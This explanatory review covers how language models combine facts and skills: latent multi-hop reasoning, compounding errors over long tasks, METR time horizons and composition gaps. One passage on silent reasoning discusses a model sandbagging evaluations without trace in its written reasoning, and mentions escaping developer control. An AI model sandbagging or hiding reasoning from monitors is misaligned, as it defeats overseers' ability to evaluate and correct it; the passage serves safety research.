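A model sometimes answers a two-hop question correctly but shows no sign of having found the bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined their 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two-hop questions it answered correctly, converting the hidden representation at each layer into the words it most resembled. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of a word, the English opposite appeared before the Spanish word. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name didn't appear at any layer.

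For 82% of the questions, the trace of the intermediate answer was either strong or almost absent. Across task types, accuracy was only weakly related to the strength of the trace, so the model could succeed with or without a strong trace.

The better predictor was how the model represents words, which is as points in a space with many dimensions. For some tasks, the same shift moves every starting word close to its answer. The better such a shift worked, the less likely the model was to show the middle step. This relationship accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks.

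A missing trace doesn't prove that the model skipped the step, since the model may hold the director's name in a form that the method can't read. But a second decoding method gave similar results, and so did experiments that intervened on the representations. A model that answers a combined question correctly may therefore have gone straight from the film to the year, so its answer is weak evidence that it can use the same two facts in a new arrangement.

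### From two hops to three

Large recent models combine real facts far more often than these experiments with small models suggest. In a January 2026 test, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions like the one about Tesla's age at death, and 34% of three-hop questions. GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered only 4% of the three-hop questions, no better than guessing.

Every model tested scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. If each additional link had the same 60% chance of success, Gemini would have answered 36% of the three-hop questions correctly, which is very close to its actual score, and 22% of the four-hop ones. Its score fell more steeply than that at four hops, as one would expect of a model that runs out of layers. The comparison is rough, though, because the longer questions also used somewhat different facts.

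The scores also depend on how many tokens the model can spread its computation over, not just on its depth. Gemini's prompts ended with a meaningless count from 1 to 300, and without it the scores fell to 46% and 18%. The count adds tokens but no layers, and it gives the model no place to write down an intermediate answer.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from retrieving facts from memory. Claude Opus 4.5 answered fewer than a third of the two-hop questions from memory. When the prompt supplied the facts as lookup tables, and repeated them along with the question, the model followed two-hop and three-hop chains perfectly and four-hop chains more than 75% of the time.

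The Gemini scores carry a small risk of error because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning. The test marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it, but an answer could still have been marked correct if the model reasoned and the service failed to return that reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra and the chemical element

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra moved the limit again in September 2026. Subramani compared it with the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions. Subramani told both models to give the final answer on their first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any reply.

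One of the questions asks for a chemical element, and the model has to start from Albert Einstein's birthplace to find it. Einstein was born in Ulm. The longest river through Ulm is the Danube, and the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube is Belgrade. Belgrade's international airport bears the name of an inventor. The model has to identify this inventor, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. (Subramani left the answer out of the post so that future models wouldn't learn it.)

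Subramani then shortened the chain by starting the question further along.

| Question starts from | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Astra surely knows where Einstein was born, so the fall in its success rate from 62% to 20% when it had to work that out first looks like a composition failure, not a gap in knowledge. The difference between 62% and 70% is too small to mean much with 50 attempts, so it isn't clear that having to find the Danube lowered Astra's success rate. The rise from 70% to 100% would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

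The answer is also easier to guess than it looks, because most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves only about seven likely elements. Astra could have got four out of 20 right on the longest version by guessing, so that score is no evidence that it can take six steps without writing them out. The scores on the shorter versions are much too high for guessing.

Repeated attempts at one question measure how reliably a model answers that question, but the success rate could be very different for another chain of the same length. The wider set of prompts also favors Astra, which did at least as well as Sol on all 24. When some of the facts are fairly rare, Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. He describes the test as unsystematic and invites others to add error bars and more models. There seems to be no direct replication yet.

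### Does a looped design explain the gain?

Shortly before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model was a looped transformer. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains that such a model sends its hidden representations through the same layers more than once. The open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, for example, runs its 22 layers twice, so it has the depth of a 44-layer model but stores only as much knowledge as a 22-layer one.

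Subramani suspects that looping explains Astra's results. On a second pass, the model can use its early layers again to retrieve another fact, while carrying over far more information than a single written token could hold. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence, but Subramani objects that this doesn't explain how the model could carry out more steps.

Extra depth alone is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of computation in its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 failed about nine in ten of the two-hop questions that Gemini later answered, and doubling its layers would hardly have been enough for it to answer questions with four or five hops.

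In an article on the reports about Astra, Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping but credits most of its performance to better training methods and data. Raschka also argues that looping would reduce the need for written reasoning only in the way that making a model larger does.

Experiments on small models cast doubt on that comparison. Looping fixed the failure that Zhang and colleagues studied, but Wang and Karmim each found that larger models failed in the same way as smaller ones. Adding layers doesn't help if the new layers never learn the fact needed for the second lookup, whereas looping reruns layers that already hold it. But these failures involved facts that the models had never combined in training. Astra's questions are about famous people and places, and ordinary training on more text may have taught it to use such facts at several depths.

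Looping is therefore a plausible cause of Astra's gain, but nobody has shown that it is the cause. The best test would compare two large models that differ only in whether they loop. Outsiders can't run this test on Astra because OpenAI hasn't released the model's weights.

### How long a task a model can do in silence

Silent reasoning can also be measured by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies this measure to tasks that the model must do without a chain of thought, such as mathematics, logic puzzles and spotting sabotage in another AI agent's work. Astra's estimated horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The same post cites an AI Security Institute estimate of 30 minutes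 for Astra, based on mathematics alone.

The increase is large, but the estimates are unreliable. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so the tests were too easy to find its limit. To compensate, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered their central estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. One commenter objected that nothing in the data justified the assumption, and that Astra has no well-defined horizon because its success rate doesn't fall steadily as tasks get longer.

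The other results support this objection because they vary in ways that a single time horizon doesn't show. On the real short-answer tasks, the estimated horizon is 2.5 hours if Astra has to succeed half the time, but only one minute if it has to succeed 80% of the time. Astra correctly answered 89% of a set of graduate-level science questions but solved only 15% of the KenKen number puzzles, which take people far less time.

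It is also a poor guide to how many facts a model can combine. Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts could answer the multi-hop questions Astra gets wrong in under two minutes, except for a code-breaking puzzle. But in the time-horizon tests, Astra correctly followed all 1,000 chains of lookups, some with ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. The post doesn't make clear whether the prompt supplied the facts for these chains. If it did, the perfect score fits the earlier finding that models combine facts much more easily when they don't have to remember them.

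This matters for safety tests in which evaluators read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. A model might sandbag, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. If it could work out how to do so without writing out the steps, the evaluators would find no sign of it in the reasoning. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging takes no more than three hops, which Astra can do, while escaping from a developer's control would take many more.

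Trivia questions may understate the risk. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model reasoning about its own evaluation may find the relevant facts in its prompt, or may have learned them much more thoroughly than the average trivia fact. They recommend a more direct test, in which AI agents attempt harmful tasks while another model monitors their written reasoning.

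## How small errors add up over long tasks

Written reasoning frees a model from having to fit every step into one forward pass, but each written step is another chance to make a mistake. To estimate how much this matters, suppose that each of n steps succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happens on the other steps. Suppose also that nobody repairs errors, so a single one ruins the task. The chance of getting through two steps is then p × p, and for all n steps:

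chance of completing the task = pⁿ

On a 50-step task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds about 60% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 95%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% | 69 steps |
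| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 693 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest task a model can complete at a required success rate s. This length is ln(s) ÷ ln(p), which gives the last column of the table when s is one half. Once a model is fairly reliable, cutting its error rate to a tenth lets it complete tasks about ten times as long. A benchmark of short questions would barely show this improvement, because the score would rise only from, say, 99% to 99.9%.

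### Sudden gains from steady progress

Suppose each new version of a model makes half as many errors per step as the last: 20%, then 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. On a 50-step task, the five versions would succeed about 0%, 0.5%, 8%, 28% and 53% of the time. An evaluator who ran only the whole task would see almost no progress at first and then a rapid rise, even though the error rate per step had halved each time.

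Researchers have long debated jumps like this in language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps might come from the way researchers score the tests, an argument that the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a ten-digit number counts only when every digit is correct, raising the accuracy per digit from 80% to 95% lifts the score from 11% to 60%. On a smoother measure, such as the probability the model gives to each correct token, progress looks gradual and predictable.

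Scoring doesn't explain every jump. Another survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that some jumps remain when researchers use continuous measures. The jump in the small transformer that Wang and colleagues trained until it "grokked" is probably real too. The model knew the individual facts long before it could combine them, and multiplying two nearly perfect scores can't give a low one.

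Even a jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can matter for safety, because some harms occur only if every step succeeds. Someone who completes 49 of the 50 steps of an attack may achieve nothing. Component tests can give early warning of such a jump, but only if they are very precise. A model that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials of a step without a mistake. A perfect score on 100 trials is therefore weak evidence that the model has reached the 99.9% accuracy it would need to be reliable over 200 steps.

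### Catching and repairing errors

Agents can often notice a mistake and fix it, for example by running a program they have just written. If an agent catches and fixes a fraction r of its errors, its success rate per step becomes:

p + (1 − p)r

If an agent gets 90% of steps right at the first attempt and corrects 90% of its errors, its success rate per step is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.99. Its chance of completing a 50-step task rises from 0.5% without correction to about 60% with it, even though its first attempts are no more accurate. A test that measures only first attempts can badly underestimate what a model could do in a scaffold that lets it check its work.

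But *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) warns that asking a model to reconsider its answers can spoil correct ones, and recommends that evaluators count these as well as the errors it repairs. If the agent in the example also spoils 5% of its correct steps, its success rate per step is only 94.5%, and it completes the 50-step task about 6% of the time. The more reliable a model is, the more careful its checking has to be. A model that gets 99% of steps right would do slightly worse with a check that fixed 90% of its errors but spoiled 1% of its correct steps.

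### Long chains of easy steps

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), an early study of this problem, Dziri and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4 on multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem. Accuracy fell steeply as the tasks required more steps. Dziri and colleagues argued that the models were matching pieces of the problem to patterns from their training instead of applying a general method, and that errors would build up quickly on more complex problems. These results are for 2023 models, and later models do far better on long calculations.

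Sinha and colleagues used an even simpler task to test whether models fail at long tasks when they already have the plan and all the facts. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If it had stayed 99% accurate on every turn, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake.

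Accuracy on each turn fell as the runs went on. This could have been because the text was getting longer or because it contained the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When the record contained no mistakes, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted, the worse the models did, and larger models were no less affected. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suspect it happens because models are trained to predict likely text, so they continue the pattern of errors in the record.

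Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake in a run, since there is no earlier one to copy. If nobody can repair errors, the first mistake ruins the task, and later ones make no difference. Self-conditioning therefore matters most for agents that can recover from mistakes, because it makes them less reliable when they have one to fix.

Training models to reason in writing seems to solve the problem, at least on this task. Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched on stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Telling models to check their earlier totals worked less well. Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of room for text, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made new mistakes while checking. Deleting older turns from the record also helped, but this only suits tasks in which the model needs only the latest result.

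It is harder to say how common self-conditioning is in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning. They counted cases in which an agent kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes, but an agent may do that because it doesn't know what else to try.

Written reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. The large model DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without it. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 and GPT-5 managed 2,176, at a success rate of at least 80%. By the formula, Gemini made about one uncorrected error in 540 steps, and GPT-5 about one in 10,000. This difference in error rate, less than 0.2 percentage points per step, made GPT-5's longest task 18 times as long as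 Gemini's.

### When the same step is harder in a longer task

The formula assumes that a step is as reliable in a long task as in a short one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested this with chains of simple calculations, each using the previous result. The short version of each task had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 followed by another 24. Qwen3-8B, reasoning in writing, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 of the long one.

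In a second experiment, the model's failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended there and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the same problem on longer chains. Its success on the first 48 steps was 32 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps.

For Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens. Errors also became more frequent as the model worked. If the second half of the long task had been as reliable as the first, the success rate for all 48 steps would have been roughly the square of the rate for the first 24. In the first experiment, the actual rate was about 50 percentage points lower. When Zhao supplied the correct result of step 24 and gave the model the remaining steps as a new task, the failure rate fell back to about the level of a short task.

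The same can happen when a model chains facts together. In the *ImplicitHop* tests, Kimi scored nearly perfectly on three-hop chains. At the same accuracy per hop, it would have scored about 98% on six-hop chains, more than three times its actual score. An evaluator who measures p on short tasks and raises it to a power may therefore overestimate how well the model does on long ones, because p can fall as the task grows.

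These experiments used artificial tasks with no tools, but they suggest that someone using an AI model for a long project could avoid many failures by splitting the project into short tasks and checking the results after each one. A model that fails an uninterrupted test might succeed with that kind of help.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR's data on software tasks offer a more realistic test of the formula. METR summarises an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, which researchers also applied to GPT-6 Astra's silent reasoning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better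 reasoning and tool use. In the formula, greater reliability raises p and better recovery raises r.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of these data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured task length in minutes of human work instead of steps, and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute. Its success rate then decays exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. It would complete 80% of tasks about a third as long as its half-life. In METR figures cited by *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes close to this prediction, with horizons of about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%.

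Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task:

chance of completing a task of length t = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

The parameter s sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if k equals 1, falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1, and rises if k is greater than 1. The estimate of k was below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task.

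The choice of curve makes a large difference at high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can complete tasks of about 1.7 minutes with 99% reliability if it fails at a constant rate, but tasks of only about six seconds if k is 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long, so Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". A 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent can work with almost no risk of failure.

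Zhao showed in November 2026 that METR's success curves can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. In these data, the long tasks are different tasks from the short ones, and some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of all tasks and 90% on the other half. Its average success rate is 67% at 10 steps, 48% at 50 steps and 45% at 100 steps. Its failure rate never changes within any task, but the average drops little between 50 and 100 steps because the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks by step 50. This small drop makes the agent look as though it has become more reliable.

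Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations, because differences in difficulty between tasks make such attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao used this to estimate k within tasks and found values clearly above 1, meaning a rising failure rate, for nine of the ten leading models in METR's newer data. But when he used only tasks that METR had timed on humans, none of the ten estimates was clearly above 1. The calculation also assumes that the beginning of a long task is as easy as a short task, which was false in Zhao's own experiments. It is therefore unclear whether agents become more error-prone as they work or long tasks are harder from the start.

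### Newer measurements of long tasks

Horizons have grown quickly since Ord's first analysis. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the main results, citing The Information. GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, going from o3's 110 minutes to 40 hours would mean that agents fail about 1/22 as often per minute of human work. This comparison is rough because METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks.

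The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. Before the update, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of at least eight hours but had timed people on only five. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that systematic errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

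Ordinary work may also be harder than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures. Some of that gap could come from the extrapolation, but METR's latest tests also showed a weakness in open-ended work. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent can't easily repair its errors on such a task because it can't reliably check whether a design is good.

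### Hard steps and repeated failures

Most real tasks mix easy steps with hard ones, so an average success rate can be misleading. Suppose that failures are independent and a model gets 49 steps right 99% of the time but the remaining step only 10% of the time. Its average success rate is about 97%. If every step had that rate, the model would have a 24% chance of completing all 50, but its actual chance is 6%. When failures are independent, using the average always overestimates the chance of completing a task whose steps have unequal success rates, so evaluators should focus most on the hardest step.

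Task length is a poor measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder after that. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The kind of step also matters. Yu and colleagues found that questions requiring the same number of facts had very different failure rates.

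If failures aren't independent, the formula can also underestimate the chance of success. For example, an agent might misread the instructions in one run out of ten and get every step wrong, but make no mistakes in the other nine. It would get 90% of steps right on average, so the formula would give it a 0.5% chance of completing 50 steps, when the actual chance is 90%.

When METR has models attempt the same task repeatedly, their failures are far from independent. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of the sets of attempts at a task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed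 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An agent with an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in six tries 98% of the time. GPT-5 kept failing on about a third of the tasks, so an evaluator would probably have learned little from more of the same attempts at those tasks. They may contain a step that GPT-5 can't do or a tool that it doesn't know how to use, and some of the tests may be broken.

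## Choosing and fitting together different skills

A model can also fail at a short task with easy steps if the steps call for different skills. Suppose a garage contains a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and someone asks how many items will go into a weatherproof cabinet if they store all the electrical ones there. The model has to recognize that the answer depends on which items are electrical, pick out the drill, the cords and the leaf blower, and then switch to arithmetic to get 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. The task has only two steps and requires no obscure facts.

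Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 260 human-written questions like this one in *AgentCoMa*. Each requires a commonsense choice and then one arithmetic operation. To test the steps separately, they split every question in two. For the garage question, one part asks which items go into the cabinet. The other names the drill, the cords and the leaf blower and asks only how many items that makes. They tested 61 open models, with 1.5 to 141 billion parameters, on 180 of the questions and let the models reason in writing.

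The typical model got both steps right for nearly 75% of the questions but answered only 42% of the combined questions correctly. For 16 of the more recent models, the averages were 80% and 51%. Alazraki and colleagues call this 29-percentage-point difference the compositionality gap. By Press and colleagues' definition, the gap would be a little over 40%.

The questions aren't confusing for people. When 45 volunteers with no special expertise answered them for pay, without calculators, they got both steps right for 79% of the questions and the combined question right for 83%. (Different people answered the parts and the whole, so the small difference doesn't mean that people find the whole easier.)

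Two steps of the same kind also caused the models little trouble. On MultiArith, a benchmark whose questions need two arithmetic operations, the average gap was less than one point. The gap was also negligible on questions that need two facts, where most errors came from the models not knowing one of the facts. MultiArith dates from 2015, so the models may have seen its questions in training, but the contrast suggests mixing skills is part of the problem.

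### What goes wrong when the skills are mixed

In one of the questions, a virtual fitness coach awards a medal for every sports event with at least 20 active athletes. A user has jogged alone every day for a week, played two soccer matches and four games of basketball, and run the London Marathon. The correct answer is three medals, two for soccer and one for the marathon.

Llama 3.3 70B could do both steps separately. When asked only which events had enough athletes, it chose soccer and the marathon and correctly ruled out basketball, which has ten players on the court. When the question stated the number of athletes at each event, it correctly counted three medals. But on the combined question, it decided that basketball qualified too, because a session might include several matches, and answered 2 + 4 + 1 = 7. It added correctly but made a mistake in the commonsense step, which it had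 got right when no addition was needed.

The numbers in the combined question might distract the models. Alazraki and colleagues checked this by adding the numbers to the commonsense questions without asking for a calculation. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 7 percentage points on average across the 16 models. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 81% to 63%, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama dropped only from 94% to 92%. Distraction therefore explains some of the small models' failures but few of the large models' failures.

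They also looked for the neurons (individual units of the network) that contributed most to the correct answer in two small models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the combined questions shared 39% of these neurons with the arithmetic questions but only 3% with the commonsense ones. In a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, the figures were 54% and 10%. The researchers conclude that the models rely on circuits for a single type of reasoning, arithmetic, and leave the commonsense neurons mostly inactive.

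A simpler explanation for the overlap is that the combined question and the arithmetic question have similar wording and the same answer, such as 5, whereas the answer to the commonsense question is a list of objects. Because the method identifies neurons that support a particular answer, it would probably find more overlap with arithmetic even in a model that combined the two skills perfectly. Comparing the questions a model got right with those it got wrong would be a better test.

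A model may also fail to identify what a question requires. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate kind of failure from missing knowledge and faulty reasoning. It is unlikely to explain most of the errors on AgentCoMa, because the prompts included two solved examples, each with a commonsense choice followed by a sum. In the medal question, Llama clearly identified the need to decide which events qualified, but decided wrongly.

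### Most combinations of skills are new

Alazraki and colleagues found signs that their combined questions were less like the models' training text than the separate steps were. Unfamiliarity may well make combining the steps harder, but models sometimes succeed with combinations they have almost certainly never seen.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) picked random sets of skills from a list and asked models to write a text that used every skill in the set. A list of 100 skills contains 4,950 pairs but about 75 million sets of five. With 100 possible topics for the text, there are about 7.5 billion different five-skill tasks. Few passages of ordinary writing use five particular skills at once, so most of these combinations can't have appeared in training. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, which suggests that it was combining them in new ways.

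*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) followed *Skill-Mix* with a training experiment. Researchers fine-tuned models on texts that combined one to three skills, then tested them on combinations of up to five. Some tests used only skills left out of the fine-tuning. The models improved on these too, so they had learned something about combining skills in general.

These tests tell the model which skills to use, and a short text can use several skills without any of them depending on another's result. Most practical work is harder because the model has to choose the skills itself and use the results of some in applying others.

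### When the output of one step doesn't fit the next

A computer program can fail even when each of its functions works correctly, if the functions don't fit together. In the programming language Dafny, each function has a contract that states what it requires of its input and what it guarantees about its output. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract. When one function calls another, the verifier uses only the called function's contract, not its code.

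Suppose one function adds up the digits of a number and passes the total to a second function, which accepts only non-negative numbers. The total can't be negative, but if the first function's contract omits this guarantee, the verifier rejects the program even though both functions work correctly.

In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) took programs made of two to five functions, removed the contracts and asked models to write the missing contracts. On earlier single-function benchmarks, models had produced code that passed the verifier more than 58% of the time. The best model succeeded on only 2% of these multi-function programs, even with eight attempts at each, and most models succeeded on less than 1%.

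In a 2025 preprint of the study, where the best model reached 7%, Xu and colleagues sorted 900 failures by cause. They attributed 39% to contracts that were too weak or otherwise didn't give the next function what it needed. In another 22%, the contracts or proofs contradicted the code, and in 14% the model lost track of an argument about a loop or a recursive function. The remaining quarter had other causes, such as syntax errors and timeouts. Only the first group clearly concerns how functions fit together, since the others can also occur within a single function.

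The fall from 58% to 2% also doesn't measure composition failure, because the 58% comes from single functions in other benchmarks. Xu and colleagues chose functions with complicated logic and didn't test the models on each one alone. Their programs contain 3.2 functions on average. If a model succeeded on each function 58% of the time, independently, it would get about 17% of the programs right. But if its success rate on these harder functions were only 30%, it would get about 2% right even if it had no difficulty combining them.

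*SpecRL* (2026) offers better evidence that weak contracts cause whole programs to fail. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for passing the verifier and another for contracts that ruled out wrong outputs. On a different set of Dafny programs, many with several functions, the model's single-attempt success rate rose from about 5% to 10%. With a cruder measure of accuracy in place of the second reward, the rate rose only to about 8%.

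The same kind of mismatch occurs in office work. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in seven simulated businesses, where the results of one activity feed into later ones. When agents running social media campaigns ran a script successfully and submitted its exact output, the next step rejected 3.4% of those submissions in the smallest tasks and 16.5% in the largest. Most of the rejected submissions broke rules about which earlier sources to use or how heavily a campaign could draw on an audience at that point. A test of the script alone would have counted all of them as successes.

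### Knowledge stored separately by language or format

A model may also know a fact in one form but be unable to use it in the form that the next step requires. Howe and Wingate (2026) studied an extreme case in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. They trained small models on English text written in up to eight artificial codes, so that "apple" in one code had nothing in common with "apple" in another. The models learned much of the language separately for each code, even though the codes were otherwise identical and a model could have learned the language once and used it for all of them. With eight codes, one model needed about five times as many training steps to predict text equally well.

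When the researchers gave all copies of a word the same starting representation, this disadvantage disappeared. The networks could therefore share knowledge between codes, but ordinary training didn't lead them to do so. Adding translations between the codes rarely helped. The models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly, but in most settings they still didn't combine this skill with what they had learned in one code to get better at another.

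In a second experiment, which used ordinary English, Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people and presented facts about them both in short biographies and as questions with answers. A model trained only on the biographies could complete 84% of the facts in a biography. A model trained on both formats could complete only 19%, although it answered nearly all the direct questions correctly. When the model used a separate code for each format, it completed 52%, so the two formats were competing for space in the network. In safety testing, this would mean a quiz can show that a model has a fact without showing that it can use the fact while writing a plan.

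How far this applies to large models is uncertain. The model in the second experiment had only 35 million parameters, and the researchers chose the number of invented people to fill its capacity. Even their largest models had only about a billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the problem may disappear in larger models. But they cite evidence that leading models, when not reasoning at length, often fail to recall a fact in one language if Wikipedia has it only in another.

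### Do newer models still have these problems?

Most of these failures come from small or older models, so stronger ones might combine skills without difficulty. Alazraki and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of closed models, and the results give this possibility some support. They didn't report how often these models got both steps right, but multiplying the scores on the two steps gives a good estimate. For the 16 open models, this estimate is within two points of the measured figure.

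| Model | Commonsense step | Arithmetic step | Expected if combining never failed | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4.5 | 84% | 84% | 71% | 68% |
| o1 | 80% | 84% | 67% | 60% |
| o3-mini | 88% | 88% | 77% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 98% | 92% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 94% | 86% | 71% |

The two Gemini models have a clear gap. The four OpenAI models score at most 7 points below what was expected, and GPT-4o scores above it. The OpenAI models answered only 60 questions, so a shortfall of that size could be chance, and their scores aren't directly comparable with Gemini's. Still, a large gap on these questions doesn't seem inevitable, even for models from 2024 and early 2025. The published results include no models from 2026.

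Written reasoning is a less convincing solution, at least for these questions, because all the models could already use it. Open models trained specifically to reason had gaps as large as the others. Prompting the models to write and answer their own follow-up questions reduced the average gap only from 29 to 27 points. A limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may have held back models that reason at length.

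Models have become much better at program verification. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together completed 98% of 110 moderately complex Dafny programs. They could correct their work after a failed attempt and needed two attempts on average. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested proofs about larger systems written in Rust. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 94% of the tasks, while o4-mini, which had scored below 1% on the chained Dafny programs, managed 17% to 41% depending on the scaffold.

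These results contradict the 2025 preprint's suggestion that the design of current models prevents them from reasoning across functions. They don't show how well new models write missing contracts, which is a different task. In the *SpecRL* tests, GPT-5.1 verified 11% of the programs on one attempt and 23% within eight attempts, without a chance to repair its mistakes. There seem to be no published results for 2026 models on the programs Xu and colleagues used.

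The business tasks did include 2026 models, which still failed often. Grok 4.6, the best of the five, completed 90% of the smallest tasks but only 52% of the largest, which involved about 16 times as much interaction with tools. Some of this decline would occur even if the goals within a task were independent, because misses on individual goals add up over a long task. In the largest finance tasks, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol met 86% of the individual goals but completed none of the tasks.

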